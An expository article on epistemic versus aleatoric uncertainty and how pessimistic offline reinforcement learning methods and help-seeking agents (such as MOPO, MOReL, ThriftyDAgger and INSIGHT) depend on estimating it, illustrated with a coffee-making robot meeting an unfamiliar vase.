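# Epistemic uncertainty as the common bottleneck of pessimistic agents and agents that ask for help

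## What it means for a model not to know something

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Two proposals for cautious AI agents require the agent to detect this uncertainty. A pessimistic agent chooses actions using a low estimate of their value, which it lowers further where it knows less. A help-seeking agent hands the decision to a mentor, either a human or a trusted policy, when a situation is unfamiliar. Detecting epistemic uncertainty reliably is an open research problem.

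Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, illustrates this kind of ignorance with a robot that learns to make coffee on work surfaces that hold only mugs and ingredients. When deployed, the robot finds a vase in the way. Breaking the vase could be bad, good or neutral, and all three possibilities fit the training data equally well because the data contains no vases. The robot therefore can't learn which is right by studying the same data further. Its designers could add vases to the training set, but Plaut argues that they could not do the same for everything a robot may meet, especially things that did not exist when training ended.

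Some vocabulary from reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical feedback, makes the case more exact. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. Reward is the number it receives after each action. Value is the total reward it can expect from some point until the end of the task if it follows a given policy. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, work with tasks of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. In their setting the value of taking action a in situation x at step h, and following the policy afterwards, is

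Q(x, a) = E[ r(h) + r(h+1) + … + r(H) | situation x, action a ]

where r(i) is the reward at step i and E is the average over everything that chance might do. Practice on clear tables gives the robot good estimates of Q for reaching across a clear table. A neural network returns a number for any input, so the robot also gets an estimate for reaching through a vase. It looks like all the others, and no experience stands behind it.

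The change from clear tables to cluttered ones is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is used. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns on the roads of San Francisco and then has to drive through a Boston winter. Engineers can prepare for the snow fairly easily if they expect it, but shifts that nobody expects are harder to prepare for.

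Uncertainty can come from chance as well as from ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but only the word's meaning can be settled in advance, with a dictionary. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from chance in the outcome itself and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. The robot's uncertainty about the vase is epistemic because one word from the vase's owner would reduce it, even though ten thousand more clear tables would not.

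The difference between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters when an agent can refuse, wait, or gather more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that it may not matter when the agent must act immediately.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

A single probability doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from ignorance. The sensible probability of heads is one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin whose bias is completely unknown. For the second coin, one half is an average over many possible biases, and the average alone doesn't show that the bias is unknown. To see that, one has to look at the separate hypotheses before averaging them.

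A Bayesian learner makes this possible, at least in principle. It keeps a set of hypotheses, written θ, and a posterior, which is the probability it gives to each of them after seeing the data. Each hypothesis assigns its own probabilities to the outcome Y. The spread of a set of probabilities can be measured by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A yes/no question at even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has 0. The standard decomposition is then

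H(Y) = E[ H(Y | θ) ] + I(Y; θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy of the individual hypotheses. This is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner found out which hypothesis was true. The last term, the mutual information, is the epistemic part, the uncertainty that finding this out would be expected to remove. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives this split for a family of Bayesian neural networks and uses both kinds of uncertainty to choose policies for reinforcement learning.

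Two hypotheses of equal weight about a yes/no outcome are enough to see it work.

| Probability of "yes" under the two hypotheses | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The top row is the fair coin. The middle row is the vase, if "yes" means that the owner would mind. The averaged prediction there is also 50%, so the total is still 1 bit, but each hypothesis alone gives a nearly certain prediction, with an entropy of −0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01, or about 0.08 bits. The other 0.92 bits come from not knowing which hypothesis to believe.

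In the bottom row, both hypotheses put 99% on "yes", so the epistemic part is zero, but the true answer may still be "no". Mutual information measures disagreement only among the hypotheses a learner has. If the learner formed all of them from experience with clear tables, and they all treat a vase as empty space, they will agree and the score will be zero despite the learner's ignorance of vases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the term "model uncertainty" for doubt about whether the hypothesis class, the set of explanations the learner can consider, contains the right answer. They point out that most analyses leave it out because nobody has a practical way to quantify it. An ordinary trained network is an extreme case because it amounts to one hypothesis, so its epistemic term is zero for every input. Researchers therefore use ensembles, several models trained for the same task, and treat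 their disagreement as a substitute for the spread of a posterior.

Depeweg and colleagues give a parallel split by variance for values, which are numbers rather than yes/no answers. Total variance equals the variance of the hypotheses' mean predictions plus the average variance within each hypothesis. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the middle row has a total variance of 0.25, of which about 0.24 is epistemic. Nearly all the uncertainty in that row is epistemic under both splits.

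### Calibration, ranking and bounds

Researchers judge uncertainty scores by several standards, and a score can meet one of them while it fails the others.

The most familiar idea here is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Rudner and Toner illustrate it with a system that looks for disease in retinal scans. If the system is calibrated, eight in ten of the scans it gives an 80% chance of disease do show disease.

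Another standard requires only that errors receive higher uncertainty than correct answers. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The theory of offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try anything out, asks for something stronger. Jin and colleagues require an "uncertainty quantifier", a penalty large enough to cover the estimation error. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states the condition compactly:

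| estimated update − true update | ≤ U(s, a) for all situations s and actions a, with probability at least 1 − ξ

An update here is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next situation, and ξ is a small allowance for failure. The inequality has to hold for every situation and action at once, not just on average.

A model can meet one of these standards while failing another. A model that attaches 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers and gets seventy right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot separate errors from correct answers, so its AUROC is 0.5. Plaut describes the opposite case, a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. Its confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one but is poorly calibrated. A rule that called the mentor whenever confidence fell below 0.85 would catch every error, but a planner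 that treated the 0.8 as a true probability would expect to be right 80% of the time in cases where it is always wrong.

An error bound is also independent of the other properties. With rewards between 0 and 1 over H steps, every value lies between 0 and H. If the estimates stay in that range, a penalty of H everywhere is always large enough, but it is the same for every action and so cannot rank their errors. Scores can also rank errors correctly without bounding them. If the value estimates for two actions are off by 3 and 6, scores of 0.01 and 0.02 put the errors in the right order but are 300 times too small. Calibration does not provide a bound either, because it fixes how often a model is wrong but not how large the errors are or where they occur. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the related point that a patient wants to know how reliable a medical test is in her own case, which an average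 over all patients cannot show.

How accurate the score must be depends on its use. A help trigger, the rule by which an agent decides to hand a decision to its mentor, can work with a good ranking and a sensible threshold, but a penalty that an agent subtracts from a value has to be about the right size.

All of these properties also depend on the conditions under which they were checked. Calibration and AUROC describe performance on a particular test set, and Rudner and Toner warn that a calibrated model is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data that differ meaningfully from its training data. The theoretical bounds also rest on assumptions. Jin and colleagues allow the recorded data to cover the environment arbitrarily thinly, but assume that the data come from the environment in which the agent will be judged. Their bound therefore applies even when the agent meets situations it has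 rarely or never seen, but not when the rules of the environment change.

### A dispute about the division

Some researchers doubt that the epistemic/aleatoric division is well defined, particularly for agents that can ask questions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, start from an example similar to the 99%/1% one. A learner has narrowed its hypotheses to two, one that gives "yes" a probability of 0 and one that gives it a probability of 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the hypotheses disagree, but close to its minimum if measured by how many remain. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, which is the idea behind many out-of-distribution detectors. By that measure, the learner's uncertainty can't be determined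 without knowing what data it has seen.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues had already objected to mutual information on similar grounds in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022). They argue that a measure of ignorance should be highest when the learner finds every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Mutual information is only about 0.28 bits in that case, compared with 1 bit for the learner with two hypotheses left.

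Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on whether the agent can ask questions. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. Given only those words, the uncertainty about the right answer is irreducible and so aleatoric. But the chatbot can ask which country the user means, which makes the same uncertainty reducible and so epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label becomes subjective for conversational agents. They also cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods, so the estimates did little to separate them.

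The usual defence of the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is that it was always relative to a setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman noted in 2019 that adding a feature to the data can turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) likewise argues that the boundary moves with the context and that the entropy decomposition applies once the context is fixed. This defence answers the chatbot example fairly well, but not the example with two hypotheses, where the setting is already fixed and the schools still disagree about the number. Kirchhof and colleagues themselves would keep the terms for some purposes, such as choosing which training data to collect, if authors say exactly what they mean.

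Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose to start from the decision instead. They define an agent's uncertainty as the loss it expects from the action it believes is best. The reducible part is how much that expected loss would fall, on average, after the agent received new data collected in a specified way. The coffee robot's uncertainty about the vase is therefore irreducible if the new data are more examples of clear tables, but reducible if they are the owner's answers. Under this definition, mutual information is an estimate of the reducible part, and the paper shows that it can be a bad estimate when there is little data, even in toy problems that can be solved exactly. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) offers another decomposition, with an added bias term that ties the model's beliefs to an outside standard.

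For a cautious agent, the dispute over names matters less than having a number that rises when the agent is about to make a mistake that better information would have prevented. Every definition above computes that number from the model's own beliefs or training data, and Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that a model's uncertainty alone is not a reliable sign of whether to trust the model. Is an agent's own estimate of its ignorance reliable enough for pessimism and help-seeking, which both depend on it?

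## How pessimistic value estimates use uncertainty

In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism corrects an agent's bias toward actions it has overrated. An agent that learns only from recorded experience tends to overrate actions missing from the records, and because it picks the actions with the highest estimates, it chooses the ones it has overrated most.

### Extrapolation error

Q-learning, the ancestor of many offline algorithms, improves its value estimates one recorded step at a time. Suppose that the agent took action a in situation s, received reward r and arrived in situation s′. Q-learning then moves its estimate for that action towards a target:

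target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the method can handle tasks with no fixed end. The reward r comes from the records, but the second term is the network's estimate for whichever action looks best in s′, even if nobody tried that action there.

Suppose the coffee robot has many records of reaching slowly across a table, which is worth 5, and none of reaching fast, which is worth only 1 because the coffee spills. The network's estimate for the fast reach is a guess. A guess of 0 does no harm, because the maximum is still 5. But if the guess is 9, the maximum becomes 9, and the steps leading up to the reach get targets based on it. The guesses may be too low as often as they are too high, but only those that are too high can affect the targets. The inflated values become targets for still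 earlier steps, and because a single network computes all the values, raising some can also raise others, including those of other untried actions.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) defines extrapolation error as the error that arises when the recorded data do not match the situations and actions that the current policy would visit. For tasks small enough to store every value in a table, the paper shows that Q-learning on fixed data converges to the best policy for an altered environment. In that environment, any action missing from the data ends the task and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table.

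An agent that can act in the world soon corrects such an overestimate. It tries the fast reach, spills the coffee and lowers its estimate. Overestimates can even be useful to this agent, because they lead it to explore. An offline agent can't try the reach while it learns, so it never gets that correction.

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the fault on a simulated one-legged hopping robot, using DDPG, a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions. In one experiment, two agents trained side by side with the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, the agent learned from a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon drifted to actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*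 (2019) reports a similar pattern on several Atari games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that collected their data.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Jin and colleagues show that the fault appears even when an agent makes a single choice and estimates each action's value by averaging its recorded rewards, so it does not depend on neural networks or long tasks. If the rewards have a variance of 1, an average over N trials has a standard error of 1/√N.

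Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and has 100 recorded trials, while ten others are worth 0 and have one trial each. The good action's average will be close to 0.5, but the highest of the other ten results will be about 1.5 on average. An agent that picks the highest estimate chooses a worthless action about 97% of the time, even though none of the eleven estimates is biased.

The remedy is to rank actions by a lowered value:

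pessimistic value(s, a) = estimated value(s, a) − β · u(s, a)

Here u is the agent's uncertainty about the action and β is the weight given to that uncertainty. With u = 1/√N and β = 3, the good action's estimate drops by 0.3 and each of the others drops by 3. The agent now picks the good action more than 99% of the time. Subtracting 3 from all eleven estimates would not have changed which action it picks.

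For tasks with many steps, Jin and colleagues propose pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. At each step, the algorithm estimates each action's immediate reward plus the value of what follows, subtracts the penalty, and limits the result to the range of possible values. It then picks the action with the highest result and uses that result to estimate values at the step before. Uncertainty about an action therefore also lowers the estimated value of earlier steps that lead to it.

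Their main theorem assumes that the penalty is an uncertainty quantifier, so it covers every estimation error at once, except with probability at most ξ. Write Γ for the whole penalty, β · u. Whenever the condition holds,

value of the best policy − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 · Σ E[ Γ(s, a) ]

where the sum runs over the steps of the task and E averages over the situations and actions that the best policy would meet.

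The single-choice case shows where the 2 comes from. Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest pessimistic value. Then

true(â) ≥ estimate(â) − Γ(â) ≥ estimate(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ true(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The first inequality holds because the penalty for â is at least as large as the error in its estimate, and the second because the agent preferred â to a*. The third holds because the estimate for a* is too low by at most Γ(a*). The agent can lose Γ(a*) through a low estimate and the same amount again through the penalty.

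The final bound does not contain Γ(â), so the agent's loss is limited by how well the data cover the best action, even if they cover many bad actions poorly. Without pessimism, the loss also depends on the error for the chosen action, and the agent tends to choose actions with large errors.

The theorem's bound is weak when the records rarely include what the best policy would do, or when the penalty is too large. In a task of H steps, the constant penalty of H from the earlier example gives a bound of 2H², although the worst possible loss is only H. A useful penalty has to be at least as large as the errors but still small for good actions.

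### Where the bound is known

Jin and colleagues construct a suitable penalty for linear models. These describe each situation and action by a list of d numbers, or features, written φ, and assume that expected rewards and the probabilities of the next situation are linear functions of the features. The penalty is

Γ = β · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ), with Λ = I + the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded actions

The matrix Λ records how much data there is in each direction of the feature space, so the square root is large for combinations of features that are rare in the data. In the special case of a table, which has one feature for each pair of situation and action, the formula reduces to β/√(N + 1) for a pair that occurs N times.

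The weight β equals c · d · H · √log(2dHK/ξ), where K is the number of recorded episodes and c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. If the records cover the best policy's path well enough, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times the data halves it. Jin and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case, apart from factors of d and H.

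All of this assumes that the designers already know the right features. Suppose one feature indicates whether a vase is in the way, and it was zero in every recorded episode. Reaching through a vase then keeps a large penalty, no matter how many clear tables the data contain. Without such a feature, the robot can't distinguish the cluttered table from a clear one, so it gives both the same small penalty. The theorem does not cover this case, because the rewards do not depend on the features alone, but the robot could not detect this from its own calculation.

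### Penalties for deep networks

The penalty for linear models has no proven counterpart for deep networks, which learn their own features. Methods for deep networks instead use a heuristic estimate of uncertainty, usually from an ensemble. They differ in which quantity's uncertainty they estimate and in how they apply the penalty.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next situation and the reward, and let the agent practise inside it. They lower the reward for each imagined step:

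penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

They prove a guarantee similar to that of Jin and colleagues. The learned policy's expected return is at least that of any other policy minus 2λ times the uncertainty the other policy would accumulate. The learned policy should therefore roughly match the policy that collected the data, since the model is likely to be accurate where that policy went. The proof assumes an oracle that supplies a u at least as large as the model's error everywhere.

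The working version has no oracle, so it computes u from the ensemble. Each member predicts a bell curve for the next situation, and u is the width of the widest curve. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". They also choose λ by hand, which is awkward offline because the designers cannot test the resulting policies.

What the width measures is also debatable. Yu and colleagues wanted it to capture both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls the estimator "max aleatory", while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty in such methods as ensemble disagreement. The difference between width and disagreement matters when every member predicts a narrow curve in a different place. The members then disagree strongly, as the two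 hypotheses about the vase did, but the penalty is small because the width is small.

The heuristic still worked well on several tasks. In one, Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" learning to run and changed the reward to favour jumping. Under the new reward, the best recorded episode scored 1,809, the agent trained with the penalty scored 4,017, and the agent trained without it scored 2,971, with much more variation between runs. On a second task, in which a simulated ant had to run at an angle, the best recording scored 2,312, the penalised agent 2,531 and the unpenalised agent 14. The penalised agents beat the best recordings on both tasks, so they did more than copy their data. The method was weaker on recordings from a single half-trained policy. On one walking task it scored 18 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while a rival method that stayed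 close to the recorded behaviour scored 81. Yu and colleagues suspect that such data contain too few different actions to train a good dynamics model.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a detector to classify every pair of situation and action as known or unknown, whereas Yu and colleagues use a gradual penalty. An unknown pair sends the simulated agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a negative reward at every step. In theory, a pair counts as known only if the model is guaranteed to be accurate there, so the model may still be right about an unknown pair. In practice, the detector compares the ensemble's predictions two at a time and marks a pair as unknown if the largest disagreement exceeds a threshold (*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

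MOReL's guarantee contains a term proportional to the average of γ^T, where T is the step at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. With γ = 0.99, entering at step 100 leaves about 37% of the worst-case loss, and entering at step 500 leaves less than 1%. The loss is therefore small if the best policy enters unknown territory late. In MOReL, the first unknown step ends the attempt. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty has an advantage because it lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar territory.

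*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents PBRL, a method that does not use a dynamics model. PBRL trains several value functions on the same records and uses the standard deviation of their estimates as u. It subtracts β · u from the next action's value in the Q-learning target.

They found that this was not enough, because ordinary training adjusts only the values of recorded actions and the estimates for all other actions can still take any value. PBRL therefore also samples actions from the current policy in recorded situations and trains the value of each towards its own current value minus a penalty. The weight on this second penalty starts high, when the value functions and their disagreement are both unreliable, and falls as training goes on. Bai and colleagues show that in linear models the spread of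 the value functions estimates the penalty of Jin and colleagues. Those models also pull all parameters mildly towards zero, which keeps values reasonable far from the data, but the same pull was too weak in experiments with neural networks.

Ensemble penalties are still widely used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train policies for physical robots, with a penalty on epistemic uncertainty. Another common method uses the lowest estimate in an ensemble of value functions instead of the standard deviation. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that this method needs large ensembles and often mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. They replace the lowest estimate with the worst case over a set of plausible values for all actions together.

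They also point out that more data may not help if the recorded policy avoids certain actions. Their example is an operator who must decide when to replace a machine that is wearing out. A cautious operator replaces it early, so even a very long record of that operator's decisions contains little information about running a worn machine.

### A test with perfect dynamics

MOPO and MOReL assume that errors in the dynamics model are what mislead the agent. If so, an agent trained in a perfect model should need no penalty. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones and changing nothing else. This removes the ensemble's uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and the later method MOBILE all fall to zero and the methods become identical.

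The table gives their results for three simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, and "mixed" data come from everything that policy did during training. "Medium-expert" data combine the medium data with recordings of an expert.

| Robot and data | MOBILE, learned dynamics | Any of the penalty methods, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
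|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

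The penalty methods lost more than 80% of their score in five of the nine cases when they were given perfect knowledge of the dynamics. This happens because the agent practises in short imagined runs, often of one to five steps, that start from recorded situations. Designers keep the runs short because a learned model's errors build up over long ones. Some situations can then come up only at the last step of a run, and Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states.

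The agent never acts from an edge-of-reach state, so training never adjusts the state's estimated value. That estimate is still used in the targets for the steps that lead there. This is the extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues described, except that it comes from untried states instead of untried actions. Taking the maximum favours the edge-of-reach states whose estimates happen to be highest, and the policy learns to steer towards them.

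Two further findings support this account. Without a penalty, value estimates on one walking task grew beyond 10¹⁰. Values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the learned model gave about 4, the same as the true environment. Sims and colleagues also built a small two-dimensional task with known dynamics. The failure disappeared when they supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states.

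Their own method, RAVL, drops the penalty on dynamics and uses the lowest estimate from an ensemble of value functions. It does well with true dynamics, as the last column shows, and with learned dynamics it roughly matches the best earlier methods. The older penalties probably worked partly by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recorded data, where dynamics models also disagree more. On three tasks, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the spread of RAVL's value functions was between 0.27 and 0.49.

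The result is consistent with the theorem of Jin and colleagues, which requires the penalty to cover the error in the value update for every situation and action. A penalty of zero does not cover that error at a state whose value has not been trained. The result is also consistent with the guarantee for MOPO, which assumes that the agent has found the best policy in the penalised model, since short runs prevent the agent from finding it. The agents in this test knew the dynamics exactly but still had epistemic uncertainty about value, which longer practice runs would have reduced. A penalty has to track this uncertainty about value, and uncertainty about the dynamics is only one source of it. Sims and colleagues note that dynamics models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, so other tasks may need penalties for both dynamics and value uncertainty. RAVL did better with an added dynamics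 penalty on tasks where the agent sees only images.

An agent can also be uncertain about rewards. Kidambi and colleagues assume that the reward function is known, as does the basic theory behind MOPO, although the practical version of MOPO also learns to predict rewards. A coffee robot might predict perfectly that its arm will knock the vase to the floor and shatter it, but have no idea whether the owner would mind. A penalty on its uncertainty about the dynamics would then be zero. An ensemble of value functions could reflect this uncertainty about the owner's preferences, but only if its members happened to disagree about how bad a broken vase is.

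## How agents decide when to ask for help

When the coffee robot finds a vase in its way, it can also stop and ask the owner. Most agents that ask for help use a trigger with the same basic form. At each step, the agent computes a score u(s) for its current situation s and compares it with a threshold τ:

if u(s) > τ, the mentor acts; otherwise, the agent acts

The trigger can fail to call the mentor when the agent needs help, or call the mentor when the agent doesn't need help. Raising the threshold reduces unneeded calls but makes the agent more likely to miss hazards.

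Designers rarely know which value of a score is dangerous, because a measure such as the variance of an ensemble has no natural scale. They usually compute the score on many recorded situations and set the threshold for asking at a percentile of the results. An agent with a threshold at the 99th percentile will ask in about 1% of situations like the recorded ones. Designers can choose the percentile to match the share of steps at which the mentor is willing to take a request.

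A percentile threshold controls how often the agent asks for help, but not how many hazards it catches. Suppose the threshold is set so that the agent asks on 1% of steps. If 5% of steps are hazardous, it will miss at least 80% of them. If only 0.1% are hazardous, at least 90% of its requests will be unneeded. After a distribution shift, the agent may also ask much more or less often than intended.

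### Deviation, disagreement and risk

Much of the work on help triggers comes from imitation learning, in which a robot learns to copy a mentor's actions. Small errors can lead the robot into situations the mentor never visited, where it has nothing to copy. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this by letting the robot act during training and asking the mentor for the right action in every situation it reaches, which requires many answers from the mentor.

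Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reduce the number of queries to the mentor with a variant of DAgger called SafeDAgger. They train a second network to predict, without consulting the mentor, whether the driving network's steering will deviate from the mentor's. A situation counts as unsafe if the two steering angles differ by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. They chose this threshold so that about 20% of the initial training examples would count as unsafe.

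The tests of the method used a racing simulator, and the mentor was a program that could read the simulator's full state. A network trained only on the mentor's recorded driving drove perfectly on three new tracks when the trigger could hand control to the mentor. The mentor drove about 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic, and these shares fell as training continued.

In SafeDAgger, a second network learns to predict the score, so it can fail in unfamiliar situations just as the driving network can. Zhang and Cho expect the second network to be more robust, because telling safe situations from unsafe ones is simpler than steering and because it has its own training examples. But it takes its input from the driving network's internal features, so neither network can respond to a hazard that those features don't represent.

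Deviation from the mentor is also an imperfect measure of danger. A robot gripper can stray far from the mentor's path in open space without harm, but a small deviation as it closes on an object may ruin the grasp.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, add a measure of the robot's uncertainty. They train an ensemble of policies and let the robot act only if the variance of the ensemble's proposed actions, which they call doubt, is below one threshold and the squared distance between the average proposal and the mentor's action is below another. The distance test needs the mentor's action, so the full rule makes training safer but does not save the mentor any work. A robot working alone could use only the doubt test to decide when to ask for help.

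Menda and colleagues compared the two tests on a simulated pendulum, with thresholds set so that each test let the robot act in an equally large part of the state space. The doubt test kept the robot close to familiar situations. The distance test also let it act in scattered regions, many of them dangerous, where its action matched the mentor's by chance. On the simulated half-cheetah, the doubt test again gave the better trade-off between how well the robot learned and how well robot and mentor performed together.

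These results depend on the assumption that unfamiliar situations are the dangerous ones, as Menda and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption fails when a task requires the mentor to pass close to danger regularly, because those situations are familiar but still hazardous. Menda and colleagues also give no method for choosing the two thresholds.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, take up both problems. Their robot asks for help if a situation is novel, as measured by the ensemble's variance, or if it is risky:

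risk(s, a) = 1 − estimated discounted probability of completing the task after action a

Each threshold depends on the mentor's budget. A budget of 1% puts both the novelty and risk thresholds at the 99th percentile of the scores in situations the robot has already visited. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered a handover at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. Each rate was close to 1%, but together they came to nearly 2%. The robot regains control only when its proposed action is close to the mentor's and its risk is below the median, so that control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

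Hoque and colleagues removed the novelty and risk scores in turn. After training with both, the robot completed the peg task alone in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when either score was missing. With help available, it succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts using both scores, 18 using only novelty and 12 using only risk. The samples are small, but they suggest that novelty mattered more for getting help at the right moment. Hoque and colleagues point out that the risk estimate can be fairly crude because it only has to separate risky situations from the rest.

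### A classifier trained on token uncertainty

Newer robots often run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One such model, π0-FAST, generates movements as a sequence of tokens, the units language models use for text. It assigns a probability to every possible token, so researchers can apply uncertainty measures developed for language models. An earlier method, KnowNo, used such probabilities to decide when a language-model planner should ask for help, but that planner chose among a few options described in words.

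*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) computes four numbers for each token: entropy, negative log-probability, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty based on the model's raw output scores. A small transformer takes the whole sequence as input and produces a help score for the step, which covers one short burst of movement.

They adapted π0-FAST to a robot arm in a toy kitchen and recorded it on four tasks: lifting a carrot, lifting an eggplant, putting corn in a pot and putting the pot in the sink. They collected 160 episodes in familiar conditions and 469 with changed positions and orientations or unfamiliar objects. They compared two kinds of training labels. For step labels, an annotator marked every step at which the robot's action did not contribute to the task. Episode labels recorded only whether the attempt succeeded. These take less work to produce and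 are more objective, but they do not show where the robot needed help.

The table compares the two versions with a simpler trigger that asks for help when entropy crosses a threshold. The threshold was calibrated on step labels to miss at most 20% of the steps that need help. Precision is the share of requests made at steps labeled as needing help, and recall is the share of those steps at which the trigger fires.

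| Trigger | Conditions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, step labels | Familiar | 89% | 80% | 78% |
| Classifier, episode labels | Familiar | 76% | 85% | 19% |
| Entropy threshold | Familiar | 48% | 32% | 82% |
| Classifier, step labels | Shifted | 69% | 73% | 43% |
| Classifier, episode labels | Shifted | 59% | 71% | 10% |
| Entropy threshold | Shifted | 50% | 45% | 75% |

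The classifier trained on step labels was clearly the best in familiar conditions, but after the shift it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. The entropy threshold caught more of them, but it asked so often that its overall accuracy was no better than chance. The trigger trained on episode labels rarely interrupted. In a separate real-time test, it fired at 0.8% of steps in successful episodes and 10.5% in failed ones, compared with 4.7% and 47.2% for the version trained on step labels.

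Transfer to simulation was more encouraging. Karli and colleagues trained a classifier with step labels on all the kitchen data, then tested it on simulated tasks performed by a differently tuned copy of π0-FAST. It judged 82% of episodes correctly, compared with 94% for a classifier trained on the simulated tasks.

The labels limit what this kind of trigger can learn to detect. Karli and colleagues acknowledge that judging progress is subjective. Pushing straight through the vase may well also count as progress towards making coffee for the coffee robot. ThriftyDAgger's risk score has the same problem, because it estimates whether the robot will finish the task, not what the robot will break on the way.

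### Failure detectors for robot policies

Other researchers try to predict failure without relying mainly on the model's uncertainty. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a vision-language-action model's internal features from successful and failed attempts at several tasks, then tests it on unseen tasks. *SAFE* argues against relying on unfamiliarity because a general-purpose robot meets new tasks all the time and can often do them, so a detector that treats everything new as a failure would constantly interrupt it.

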